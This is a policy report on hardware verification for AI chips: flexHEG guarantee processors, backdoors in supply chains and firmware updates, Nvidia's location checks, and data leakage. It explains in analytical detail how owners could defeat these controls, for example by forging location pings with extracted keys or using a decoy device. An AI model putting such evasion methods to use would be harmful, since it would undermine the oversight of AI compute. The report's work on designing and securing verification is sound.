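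Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding such features to all leading designs would take one to four years. Once the new chips were on sale, older ones would remain useful for frontier development for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. Protected chips would therefore displace the older ones at the frontier 3.7 to 7.9 years after the manufacturer started work, or between the second half of 2030 and late 2034 if work began in December 2026. Even then, the older chips could still run existing models, so a treaty restricting such use would have to cover them separately.

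Retrofitting avoids much of this delay. For retrofits by outside engineers, Petrie and Aarne favour replacing the network card, which carries data between servers, with one that contains a guarantee processor. They estimate that a full system could be in use within two to four years if it proved easy to integrate. An owner might find it easier to disconnect an added component, or feed it false data, than a built-in one, so the enclosure would have to cover the card, the GPU and the connection between them. The network card also does not carry the data that GPUs within a rack exchange over NVLink, so the guarantee processor would need another way to check that work.

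The two-to-four-year estimate may be optimistic. The American think tank IFP has published a proposal by one of the flexHEG researchers for a three-year programme costing about $30 million. The programme would aim to produce a mature prototype, which industry would then have to develop into a product.

Seals and cameras could be ready sooner. Petrie and Aarne estimate that a team could adapt existing methods to AI hardware with 2 to 10 person-years of work and have them ready to deploy in one to three years. An agreement that began before 2030 would probably have to rely mainly on these methods and regular inspections.

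## Ruling out backdoors in design, manufacture and updates

An enclosure protects a device only if the device was uncompromised when it was sealed. If the chip inside has a backdoor, a hidden function that lets someone bypass its protections, the seals will stay intact and the signatures valid. A malicious change to the circuits, called a hardware trojan, can lie dormant until a certain date or signal activates it. Attestation would not reveal the trojan, because a chip measures its firmware and configuration but not its circuits.

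In a monitoring agreement, the chip owner could use a backdoor to send false reports, and the verifier's side could use one to spy on the owner or sabotage its AI work. Intent is hard to prove, since a deliberate flaw in firmware can look just like an accidental one.

### Why a state might attack the supply chain

Ansari ranks supply-chain compromise above chip-by-chip tampering as a threat from states. Tampering must be repeated for each chip, whereas a single change during design, fabrication or packaging can spread through a whole production run.

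Suppose planting a backdoor costs $100 million and using it costs nothing per chip. In the earlier example, an attack at $20,000 per chip cost $210 million for 10,000 chips, and it would cost about $2 billion for 100,000. The backdoor would cost $100 million in both cases. It also needs no team of specialists to open devices, and an inspector who compares two chips from the same run will find no difference. The ranking therefore holds even if states can afford more chip-by-chip tampering than Ansari assumes.

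An attacker needs access to the supply chain to plant a backdoor. Because of Nvidia's and TSMC's dominance, the United States and Taiwan are much better placed to do this than China is. The reverse is true for chips that China designs and makes itself. A treaty could also create new opportunities for interference, because the states it monitors may help design the monitoring hardware. Petrie and Aarne warn that such a state could push for an enclosure design that it knows how to defeat with a particular type of laser attack.

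### From the design to the latest update

The table follows a guarantee processor through its life.

| Stage | Who could interfere | What they could gain | Main check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | An employee, a supplier of ready-made circuits, or a state that helps write the specification | False reports, spying or sabotage, through a flaw in the official design | Open review of every design choice |
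| Fabrication | Factory staff, or a government with power over them | The same, through circuits that differ from the design | Inspectors in the factory and scans of random chips |
| Packaging and assembly | The contractor that joins the chip to the AI chip, board and enclosure | Spying through an added component, or AI chips with no monitor | Independent tests, and AI chips that work only with their own monitor |
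| Shipping | Carriers, customs officers or intelligence agencies | Altered devices for a chosen customer | Tamper-evident packaging and random allocation |
| Updates | Whoever controls the signing keys | New behaviour on every chip already in use | Public code and signatures from several parties |

Aarne and Petrie describe how an international body might oversee production. It would lock the factory's equipment so that it makes only the approved design, and one of the body's representatives would have to authorise any change. Each major bloc would keep someone on site. A separate organisation would test every guarantee processor, with chips assigned to test centres at random.

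Testers would then examine about one finished device in 1,000 much more thoroughly, feeding it unexpected inputs, triggering its tamper response and comparing detailed images of its circuits with the design. If an attacker had slipped in 1,000 bad devices, the sample would have a 63% chance of including at least one. The chance would be 95% for 3,000 bad devices and about 10% for 100.

A small batch of bad devices is therefore the hardest to catch, and a single one may be enough to steal a model. Aarne and Petrie also propose allocating finished devices to customers at random, so that an attacker could not count on buying the bad ones or sending them to a chosen victim.

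They conclude that even an imperfect version of this system would probably make production harder to attack than other parts of the scheme. This is plausible for a small processor on its own production line. The system is harder to apply to the AI chips, because they come from commercial factories whose other customers might object to foreign inspectors. The checks also can't catch a backdoor already in the approved design, because they compare the product with that design.

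### Sabotage through the monitor

A state that accepts monitoring must put a device it may not trust next to its most valuable computers. Petrie and Aarne warn that a rival could use this device to shut down AI chips at a chosen moment, or to slow development by introducing small, unpredictable errors. They compare the second method to Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010 that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear site while the operators' screens showed normal readings.

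Keeping the chips off the internet would make spying much harder. Petrie and Aarne suggest that licences could still arrive through a data diode, a link that carries data in only one direction. But a licence could contain a hidden trigger for a backdoor, and a backdoor with a timer could activate without any signal.

The damage a backdoor could cause depends on what the guarantee processor is able to do. If it can only read data and sign reports, it might leak secrets or sign false reports, but it can't corrupt a calculation. If it can block data, it can stop the work. Write access to the AI chip's memory is the most dangerous, because the processor could then change a model during training. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) say in *Interim Report*, an early description of flexHEG, that such access would be useful for some guarantees, such as making sure that training starts from random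 weights. A state that fears sabotage would have good reason to refuse this access. The state could also repeat a sample of its calculations on unmonitored hardware and compare the results.

### China's allegations about the H20

This fear became public in a dispute over the H20, a chip that Nvidia developed for China to comply with US export restrictions. The Trump administration blocked its sale in April 2025 and lifted the block in mid-July. On 31 July, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor safety risks", as Tang (2025) reported in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops*. The regulator also asked for supporting materials, according to Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025).

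The regulator gave two main grounds. According to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*, it said that US lawmakers had called for tracking functions in exported chips, and that American AI experts, whom it did not name, had revealed that Nvidia's tracking and remote-shutdown technologies were already mature. Neither is evidence that the H20 contained a backdoor. The lawmakers wanted a future requirement, which Congress had not passed, and the experts' alleged statement was about what Nvidia could build.

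Nvidia denied the allegation and argued against such functions in general in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. It said that a built-in kill switch, which lets someone disable a chip remotely, would be a permanent flaw that hackers could exploit and would damage trust in American technology. It cited the Clipper Chip, which the US National Security Agency (NSA) introduced in 1993. Researchers soon found serious flaws in the chip, which encrypted communications but had a backdoor for the government.

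Nvidia's denial doesn't prove there is no backdoor either, because the company had a commercial interest in reassuring Chinese buyers and outsiders can't inspect enough of an Nvidia GPU to settle the question. China also had an interest in moving those buyers to domestic chips. In August 2025, Chinese authorities discouraged companies from using the H20, especially for government or national security work, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). A buyer who can't rule out a backdoor may reasonably avoid the chip even without evidence that one exists.

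Later events have made the claim about Nvidia's abilities more believable. In November 2026, US Representative Bill Foster said in an interview with MIT Technology Review that Nvidia had privately acknowledged it could meet proposed location requirements, according to a summary in Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026). Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for comment. Foster's account concerns location, not remote shutdown or a hidden function in the H20.

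Nvidia's argument is strongest against a secret switch that one company or government controls. The flexHEG proposal tries to avoid both the secrecy and the control by a single party, with a public design and shared authority over updates. Even so, if the chips share a mechanism that can stop them, a flaw in it might let an attacker stop all of them. Nvidia also said it preferred optional software that customers control, but Martin reported that it later required some foreign cloud companies to run Fleet Intelligence, which is harder to describe as optional.

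### What Crypto AG's customers could not see

States have good historical reasons to reject a supplier's assurances. Crypto AG, a Swiss company, sold encryption machines to more than 120 countries. In 2020, the *Washington Post* and the German broadcaster ZDF revealed that the CIA and West German intelligence had secretly bought the company in 1970. The two agencies had rigged many of its machines so that they could read customers' messages. Germany left the arrangement in the 1990s, but the CIA continued until 2018.

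The machines did encrypt messages, so customers saw little sign of the weakness in ordinary use. Switzerland's neutrality also made the supplier look safe. Iran became suspicious and arrested one of the company's salesmen in 1992, but he did not know about the arrangement. Sincere denials from a supplier's staff therefore do not rule out a backdoor.

This case shows why a state might demand to inspect monitoring hardware itself, and why choosing a supplier from a neutral country would not be enough. It doesn't make the allegation about the H20 more likely to be true.

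### Open designs

If the design is open, each state can have its own experts check it for backdoors. Aarne and Petrie suggest OpenTitan and Caliptra, two open designs for a root of trust, and seL4, an open operating-system kernel, as possible starting points. This approach suits software and a processor's logical design, because reviewers can sometimes prove mathematically that these meet a specification. Physical defences are harder to check this way, so Aarne and Petrie would prefer rival states to design the enclosure together.

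Aarne and Petrie argue that publishing the design would do little to help the main attackers, who would be the participating states and would know how the system worked anyway. Secrecy would mostly hinder independent researchers who might find flaws.

A backdoor can survive in a public design. Aarne and Petrie mention speculation that the NSA deliberately weakened two US encryption standards, including the random-number generator Dual_EC_DRBG. Its specification was public but included constants whose origin nobody had adequately explained. Someone who had chosen those constants in a certain way could have predicted the generator's output. Reviewers therefore need a reason for every design choice, and should be able to reject a choice when an equally good alternative is less suspicious.

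The AI chip also stays closed even if the guarantee processor is made public. A separate guarantee processor can limit the harm by controlling what enters and leaves the AI chip, but it can't show that the chip calculates correctly. The owner would still have to trust the AI chip's manufacturer or test the results.

### Comparing chips with their designs

To find out whether a factory followed the design, investigators can remove a chip's layers one by one and photograph them with an electron microscope. Puschner, Moos and colleagues tested this method in *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023). One team made 40 small changes to the design files for four real chips, so that the files no longer matched the chips, and another team looked for the mismatches.

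The second team found 37 of the 40 changes. It missed three on the 28-nanometre chip and none on the chips made with 90-, 65- and 40-nanometre technology. It also raised about 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million standard cells, the small circuit blocks from which designers build a chip. That is roughly one false alarm per 3,000 cells, few enough for people to examine every alarm.

Leading AI chips have far smaller features than any of the chips in this test, and an H100 has 80 billion transistors. The results are therefore more encouraging for a simple guarantee processor, which a factory could make with older technology. However, a processor made this way might be too slow to recheck the work of one of the 192 main computing units in a Blackwell GPU, as Petrie and Aarne would like it to be able to do.

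If an attacker changes the pattern that the factory prints on every chip, any chip that investigators pick will contain the trojan. Finding it then depends on whether the scan can recognise the change, and scanning more chips may not help if it can't. Some trojans might alter the chemical treatment of a few transistors without changing their visible layout. Scanning also destroys the chip, so it can't clear the particular device a customer will use.

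### Reconfigurable chips and rival processors

Deciding on the circuits after manufacture can also limit the factory's power. A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is a chip made of general-purpose blocks that its user can connect in different ways. Petrie and Aarne note that its regular structure might make physical changes easier to spot. The user can also choose among many arrangements that do the same job, so the factory can't predict which blocks will handle an important secret. But an FPGA needs fixed circuits to load the arrangement, and an attacker could put a trojan in them. FPGAs are also generally slower than chips built for one task.

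Rival states could instead each supply a guarantee processor. In the simplest version, two processors receive the same data and the device accepts a result only if they agree. A backdoor in one processor then can't produce a false report by itself. However, a supplier that wanted to sabotage the device could stop it by making its own processor disagree.

If a device has three processors, each from a different supplier, two can outvote the third. If processor A falsely approves a training run that exceeds its limit, B and C reject it, and so does the device. If A rejects a lawful run, B and C can approve it. Two suppliers would have to collude, or make the same mistake, to produce a wrong result.

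Voting does more to protect the results than to keep the data secret. All three processors receive the data, and a compromised one might leak some of it without changing its vote, for example by varying how long it takes to answer. The circuit that counts the votes is also a single point of failure. Aarne and Petrie suggest protecting it with several nested enclosures, each from a different bloc. They think the extra hardware could be affordable if it raised security's share of the system's cost from about 5% to 10%.

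The blocs could swap production of the enclosures alone, with each making the ones that go around its rival's chips. This would give each bloc a strong reason to build an enclosure its rival could not open. Aarne and Petrie would not extend the swap to guarantee processors, because a bloc could hide a flaw that let it restrict its rival's chips.

### Who can approve an update

These checks could become worthless if one party could later install new firmware on its own. FlexHEG would therefore accept an update only if enough parties had signed it. The 2024 flexHEG report adds that chip owners could compile updates from public source code. Each party could do this before signing and compare the fingerprint of its compiled version with that of the update, to check that the update matched the code its experts had reviewed.

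Suppose five parties hold keys and any three can approve an update. To get a harmful update approved, three parties would have to collude or an attacker would have to steal three keys. Three parties could also block an urgent repair by refusing to sign it, but two could not, because the other three could still approve it.

In general, if an update needs k signatures from n parties, k parties can approve a harmful update and n − k + 1 can block a repair. For five parties, the choices are:

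| Signatures needed | Parties needed to slip in a harmful update | Parties needed to block a repair |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 |

These numbers mean little if the parties aren't independent. If three of the five are close allies, they could approve rules that disable the other two's chips. They might also make their control permanent, because Petrie and Aarne's design lets an update change who can approve later ones. The designers could prevent this by building the voting rules permanently into the hardware, but then nobody could correct a mistake in those rules.

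Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on a veto, as in the last row of the table. That gives the best protection against harmful updates but the worst against blocked repairs. A lower threshold for urgent repairs would help, but a chip can't distinguish a real repair from a backdoor labelled as a repair. Petrie and Aarne suggest a narrower exception, in which fewer signatures are enough to change certain settings within a fixed range. This would speed up small adjustments, but fixing most security flaws requires new code.

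Vetoes are even more dangerous if firmware expires. Under one flexHEG proposal, each version would expire after about three months, and chips without a newer one would then lock, which would force owners to install new rules. But a state that had secretly bypassed the limits on its own chips could refuse to sign the next version and wait for everyone else's chips to stop working.

Aarne and Petrie would therefore let a smaller group, such as a majority, extend the life of the current version. If the group is too small, its members could publicly approve stricter rules while secretly extending the old ones for their own data centres. One possible safeguard is to keep each party's signing key inside a guarantee processor that numbers every signature and will not sign conflicting versions. Aarne and Petrie leave the details to future research. The parties would also first have to rule out backdoors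 in those processors.

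## Judging a deployed system: location checks on AI chips

Location verification is further along than most other hardware monitoring. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use its location-verification tool, Fleet Intelligence. Neoclouds are newer cloud companies that mainly rent out GPUs. Nvidia introduced the tool in 2025 and says it already covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. The company gave no start date for the requirement, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026).

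The aim is to stop smuggling. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in *Diversion and resale* (2026) that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025. Its median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total computing power. So smugglers have probably moved several times as many GPUs as Fleet Intelligence covers. The new requirement also doesn't cover shell companies that pose as ordinary businesses, because they are not neoclouds.

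### What Fleet Intelligence collects

Nvidia's tool combines telemetry (automatic readings from servers) with network delays to judge whether chips are at their authorised sites, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*. Martin reported that Nvidia offers it free for viewing a worldwide fleet of GPUs, monitoring their health and checking their integrity with cryptography. When Nvidia first described the service in December 2025, the readings included power use, how busy each GPU was, and errors.

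A program on each server sends these readings to a portal that Nvidia hosts, where the customer can see them. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces export controls, becomes involved when it audits a customer. Nvidia says customers can use the tool to verify the identity and location of their products for such audits, and it does not mention a live feed to the government in its announcement.

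The program that collects the readings is ordinary open-source software on a machine the customer administers, so a dishonest customer could change it to send false power figures. The GPU's signed attestation report is much harder to fake, but it does not cover power use or location.

How hard the location check is to fake depends on what the GPU signs. Nellis and Martina reported in *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* that the check would use the GPU's confidential-computing functions and time its replies to Nvidia's servers. The owner would need the GPU's key to fake a signed reply, but would only have to change a number if software on the customer's server measures and reports the delay. Nvidia's November announcement did not explain which parts of the check the GPU signs. A verifier should require signed replies, timed by a server the owner does not control.

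### How delay limits distance

Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, roughly two-thirds of the speed of light in a vacuum. Suppose an exporter has permission to send a GPU to Johor in Malaysia, just across the water from Singapore, and a server in Singapore receives the GPU's reply 1 millisecond after sending a challenge. That millisecond covers the trip both ways, so the GPU must be within about 100 kilometres of the server. Southern China is about 2,600 kilometres away, so a round trip by fibre would take at least 26 milliseconds.

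An owner can delay a reply but cannot make the signal travel faster, so the reply time gives only an upper bound on the chip's distance. The owner of a GPU in China could not make it appear to be in Johor, though a delay could make a GPU in Johor appear to be as far away as China. A slow reply does not prove smuggling, because the network may be congested or the cable may take an indirect route.

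This protection disappears if the verifier treats delays as estimates of distance instead of upper limits. An owner could then add a different delay to the reply for each server and shift the estimated position towards a place of its choice. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* treats delays as limits, so each server's timing defines a disk on the map, and the GPU must lie where all the disks overlap. Network detours enlarge the disks, which makes the result less precise but still correct.

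The verifier also has to know where its own servers are. In that paper's experiment, 169 servers responded, and one recorded a reply that seemed impossibly fast because the server's registered position was wrong. The method could discard this reading because it conflicted with the others.

A determined owner could make a chip appear somewhat closer than it is in two ways. The first is to use a microwave link, which carries signals at nearly the speed of light in a vacuum, so a cautious verifier should count each millisecond of round-trip time as 150 kilometres, not 100. The second, which could matter much more, is to shorten the time the GPU needs to sign its reply. If signing normally takes 50 milliseconds and the verifier subtracts this from every result, an owner who found a way to sign in 40 could hide about 1,000 kilometres of distance over fibre. Subtracting nothing would be safe, but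 would add 5,000 kilometres to the radius of every disk.

Location checks on AI chips are accurate to about 20 miles (32 kilometres) at best, according to Voltgrid News, which cites researchers at Georgetown University. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an unsigned briefing based on interviews with academics, puts the median error below 100 kilometres and stresses that it depends on how densely the landmark servers are spaced. Fewer than 500 of these servers could cover the world, according to AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* Checks this accurate can easily distinguish Malaysia from China, but often can't distinguish Johor from Singapore.

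### CSET's assessment

In *Tracking AI Chips* (September 2026), Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) assessed the main methods for checking a chip's location. They judged each method by whether it was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. The table lists the methods, with one simple way an owner might try to cheat each.

| Method | How it works | How an owner might cheat |
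|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | An inspector visits the site | Bring the chips back before an expected visit |
| Mail-in inspection | The owner sends chips to an inspector | Move the chips once they come back |
| Video inspection | The owner shows the chips on camera | Film at a different site |
| Inventory software | A program or database lists the chips | Enter false records |
| Satellite positioning | A receiver calculates its position from GPS signals | Broadcast fake signals |
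| Network topology | The verifier infers a position from the networks a chip connects to | Route traffic through another country |
| Ping-based verification | Trusted servers time the chip's replies | Copy the chip's key to a decoy |

CSET found that only physical inspections and ping-based verification met all four criteria. The other methods fell short on security, and some also on verifiability or accuracy. An earlier study by the think tank IAPS, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, also preferred network delay to GPS because delay is harder to fake, although less precise. Fleet Intelligence's use of network delay could meet CSET's criteria if Nvidia protects the replies properly, but its view of the fleet resembles inventory software, which CSET considers insecure.

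CSET simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare the costs of pings and physical inspections. Feldgoise told Tavenner in an interview in *Should We Track AI Chips?* that inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than pings in any scenario. CSET describes the cost of location verification as "feasible but non-trivial". The comparison is most useful for deciding how to catch ordinary smugglers. If an owner could forge every reply, pings would find nothing however much was spent on them, which is a good reason to follow CSET's advice and add a few inspections.

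CSET expects pings to give BIS leads to investigate and to make smugglers spend money getting around them. Feldgoise said it is unknowable how much smuggling this would deter. CSET also warns that location checks have significant shortcomings, which it thinks the debate has neglected.

One weakness of location checks is that an owner can stop answering them and blame a breakdown. At the interruption rate of Meta's Llama 3 training run, a fleet of 100,000 GPUs would have about 54 interruptions a day. A verifier would still quickly notice if 2,400 GPUs, the number in the Malaysian smuggling case that CNAS describes, suddenly stopped answering. But the GPUs might already be on their way to China, and their last answers would show only where they had been.

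Pings also cannot reach a data centre with no outside network connection. For these sites, the CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for compulsory location checks, suggests on-site audits.

CSET recommends that BIS initially let companies use any method that meets the criteria, and decide after a trial period whether to require a particular one. A single body should be responsible for knowing where each chip is supposed to be, even after several resales. CSET also wants a BIS-certified third party to run the landmark servers and collect the results, to avoid conflicts of interest.

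Nvidia's arrangement lacks this independence. Nvidia sells the GPUs, operates the service and carries out its own checks at customers' sites after delivery, so it could lose a customer by finding a violation. Its new chief compliance officer will report to the chief executive and the board, which may help, but the officer will still work for Nvidia. An outside operator would have no sales to lose, but it would still depend on Nvidia for the chips' keys and certificates.

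### The circle between location and keys

A successful ping shows that something with the right key answered from nearby. ASF and GeoComply's *The Chip Security Act* (2026), a paper supporting location checks, assumes that each chip holds an "unextractable" private key. GeoComply sells location-verification technology, so it has a commercial interest in that assumption being true.

Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, reject the assumption that a chip's keys are secure, because laboratory tools such as focused ion beams might extract them. The owner could then leave a decoy device in Johor that uses the keys to answer location pings while the GPU runs in China.

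Designers of confidential computing have meanwhile been using location to make up for weak keys. *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025) argued that attestation should also show that a machine is in a trusted data centre, because TEEs do not stop every physical attack. After researchers showed that they could copy keys from servers, Rezabek and colleagues built their prototype for this purpose, and *TEE Anchor* (2026) proposed having organisations vouch for machines. Combining the two approaches can produce a circular argument:

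- The location is genuine because the key has never left the chip.
- The key has never left the chip because the machine is in a safe location.

An owner who has copied the key can satisfy both statements. The decoy answers from the approved site, and the verifier takes that location as evidence that nobody has copied the key.

A trustworthy party with independent knowledge of the machine would remove this circularity. Rezabek and colleagues rely on a cloud company's statements about its own buildings instead of pings, but this does not help when the suspect is the company, such as a neocloud accused of smuggling.

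Copying keys is also of limited use to a smuggler, who needs both the key and a working GPU. An extraction method that destroys the chip therefore doesn't help. Each GPU has its own key, and the cheap attacks on server memory did not reach the keys in Nvidia's GPUs. A firmware flaw that exposed those keys would be far more dangerous.

### Recognising a chip without a key

Tee and Happel propose identifying each GPU by tiny manufacturing differences. Their program makes different parts of the GPU race to update a shared counter and records the order in which they succeed. This order differs between GPUs. A random number, called a seed, changes the conditions of the race, so the owner cannot reuse an old answer. The manufacturer would record each GPU's results for many seeds before selling it, and the verifier would later send one of those seeds as a challenge.

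In a test on 24 rented Nvidia H200 GPUs, with two seeds and ten runs per seed, the program identified the right GPU from a single run 98.8% of the time. Taking the better match from two runs raised this to 100%. A working scheme would have to distinguish hundreds of thousands of GPUs, including after years of use and at different temperatures. It would also have to reject GPUs it had never recorded, whereas the accuracy test only matched each run to the closest of the 24.

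Timing is a harder problem. Each run takes about 2.9 seconds, so an owner who made the program 1% faster, for example by raising the GPU's clock speed, would save 29 milliseconds. That is enough to hide the delay from 2,900 kilometres of fibre, more than the distance from Singapore to southern China. Tee and Happel recognise this danger in general terms, and they also note that an owner might learn to simulate the GPU.

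Recording enough fingerprints to check a GPU daily for five years, with a new seed each day, would also add about 12 hours of testing per GPU before sale, assuming eight runs per seed as in the experiment. Checking weekly instead would reduce the added testing to less than two hours.

A simpler way to avoid this circularity is for an inspector to examine the GPU on site and seal it. Frequent pings could then help show that it has stayed there. If extracting a key meant taking the GPU to a laboratory for several days, hourly answers would make it unlikely that the key had been extracted. After a long gap in the answers, the inspector would have to return. Frequent pings would not help against a firmware attack, which need not interrupt them.

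### What the data reveals and who objects

Even an honest provider discloses commercial information through Fleet Intelligence. The locations reveal its sites, the number of GPUs reveals its capacity, and the readings show how heavily customers use the machines. Patterns in power use could also reveal when a developer is training a model. Nvidia would receive this information about companies that compete with its other customers. A location check alone needs only the GPU's identity, a signed reply and the time the reply took.

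Supporters of location checks have focused on a different fear, government surveillance. The CAIS Action Fund argues that under the proposed Chip Security Act, companies would hold the location data and notify the authorities only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. This would protect a provider from routine monitoring by the US government, but not by Nvidia.

Nvidia has become more willing to impose checks. In 2025 it said it preferred optional software. It later required cloud providers in Southeast Asia to join a monitoring programme to be official partners, according to a report cited in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. However, Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the company as reluctant to endorse the Chip Security Act.

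Newsroom America reported that the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the act in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". "Infeasible" is hard to defend when a tool covers 100,000 GPUs. "Untested" is a fairer criticism, because running the software for cooperative customers does not test it against a customer who cheats.

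Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, a US company that supplies servers to Asian data centres and has a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that it would adopt Fleet Intelligence if this helped its customers get export approval. He was more worried that new export rules could end up "vilifying an entire region" and delaying honest buyers who had already passed background checks.

CSIS questions whether embedded controls would preserve global trust in American technology. China already showed distrust when it questioned Nvidia about the H20. Software experts told Nellis and Martina that Nvidia could add location checks without weakening its chips' security. That may reassure a buyer worried about hackers, but not a state that objects to its chips reporting to an American company at all.

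### The law in December 2026

As of 5 December 2026, the Chip Security Act was not law. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026. According to Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), this version would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a security mechanism on exported chips, and the department could choose pings, on-site audits or another method. Rehman objects that the audits need only be "periodic", not random or at very short notice.

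In mid-November, the Chip Security Act was one of three chip-security bills that senators were considering for the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. On 3 December, Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed a group of chip measures that committee members want in that bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The article does not name the measures, so it is weak evidence that the act will pass.

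The US rules on remote access took effect on 19 November, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. BIS (2026) issued them to stop companies from getting around export restrictions by renting computing power in third countries. Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The same applies if a customer's ultimate parent company is based there.

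"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it processes. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. Data centres that already provide this much have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. The rules also add licence requirements for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for certain US-owned buyers. The rules are interim, and BIS is accepting comments until 19 January.

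Location checks can help enforce the controls on shipments, but not the limits on remote customers. A GPU in Johor could answer every ping correctly while a company in Beijing rented it. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* made the same objection in 2025, with the example of a GPU in Singapore that might serve either an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. To find out which, a verifier needs the provider's customer records, including who ultimately owns each customer. It may also have to compare records between providers, because the threshold applies to a single data centre or a linked group, so a customer could stay under it by renting 700 H100s from each of several unconnected companies.

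## Listing what the monitoring can leak

A verifier needs customer records to find out who really uses a rented GPU, but the provider has good reason to keep those records private. Most evidence in a monitoring scheme has the same drawback, because data detailed enough to reveal cheating can also harm an honest owner. When information leaks, the attacker is often someone other than the owner, such as a spy, a rival company, another customer on the same machine or the verifier itself.

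### Whose secrets are at risk

A developer's most valuable secret is usually the model's weights. Someone who copies them can run the model without paying to train it and can strip out its safeguards. The architecture (how the model's layers are arranged) and the training methods would help a competitor build a similar model. Xiao, Feng and colleagues point out that hiding the architecture also makes it harder for attackers to design inputs that fool the model. Training data can contain licensed works and personal information, so a leak could harm people who never dealt with the developer.

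A state may want to hide where its data centres are, how much computing power they have and what its armed forces use them for. Location checks report the sites by design, which could help an enemy choose targets for sabotage or missiles. A rival that learned how much computing power the state has would know how far ahead or behind it is, and a sudden rise in military work might reveal that the armed forces are preparing an operation.

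Monitoring can leak users' prompts, documents and identities. A prompt may contain a medical history or a draft contract. O'Gara and colleagues warn that governments could use carelessly designed mechanisms to increase surveillance and suppress legitimate activities. Revealing even the topic of a conversation may endanger a dissident.

These secrets also differ in size. A model with one trillion parameters at 8 bits each takes up 1 TB, while the fact that a large training run began on Monday takes only a few bytes. A channel far too slow to leak the weights can therefore still leak something a state would work hard to hide.

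### How a secret can get out

A leak can follow any of five routes:

- The intended report may reveal too much. An honest total of training compute, for example, gives rivals a rough idea of how capable the next model will be.
- An auditor may see raw measurements. In one scheme that Petrie and Aarne describe, the hardware takes snapshots of a chip's memory at random times and stores only their fingerprints. At the audit, the developer hands over the full snapshots, with the code and data that explain how one led to the next.
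- The monitored chip has side channels, such as its power use or radio emissions, which exist whether or not anyone is monitoring it.
- An attacker may take over the monitor. A guarantee processor that can read the AI chip's memory gives its hijacker the same access, much as the GPUBreach attack gave an ordinary program control of a GPU's memory.
- A thief may steal the verifier's stored records, which could cover many owners at once.

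Stored logs can also reveal more as methods of analysis improve. Petrie and Aarne suggest that verifiers rerun improved classifiers on old logs to find cheating they had missed. Someone who stole the logs could likewise use better methods to extract secrets from them.

### What each data source proves and exposes

Petrie and Aarne list five sources of data that a guarantee processor could use. How much sensitive information each source exposes depends on how detailed the data is and whether the raw data leaves the device.

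| Data source | What it can help prove | What it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | The model's architecture, and whether its saved states fit the declared training | Weights, training data and users' text |
| Instructions | Which calculations the chip received | Architecture and training methods |
| Network traffic | Which chips worked together and how data moved between them | The cluster's layout, and sometimes users' text |
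| Performance counters | How much arithmetic, memory access and communication took place | The scale, timing and type of work |
| Power | Whether the chip was busy and whether it was probably training | When a run started, how long it lasted and what type it was |

The contents of the chip's memory give the strongest evidence but expose the most sensitive information. A log of the chip's instructions exposes less because it can leave out the model's weights. But the log still lists the order and size of the calculations, which together come close to showing how to build the model. The log is also good evidence only if the chip carries out the instructions it receives.

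Network traffic can reveal text even if nobody reads the messages. Many large language models are mixtures of experts, which send each token (a word or part of a word) to a few of their many subnetworks, called experts. If the experts are on different GPUs, an observer may be able to tell which experts a token used by watching which GPUs become active. Nuriyev and Kulp (2026), in *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, trained a program to reconstruct text from the experts used. It recovered 91.2% of the tokens in 32-token passages that an open OpenAI model, gpt-oss-20b, had processed.

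The program received the choices from all 24 of the model's layers, so someone who saw only some of them would probably recover less. However, the choices contain much more information than is needed to identify each token. Nuriyev and Kulp estimate that they carry at most 206 bits per token, and it takes fewer than 18 bits to pick out one token from the model's vocabulary of about 201,000.

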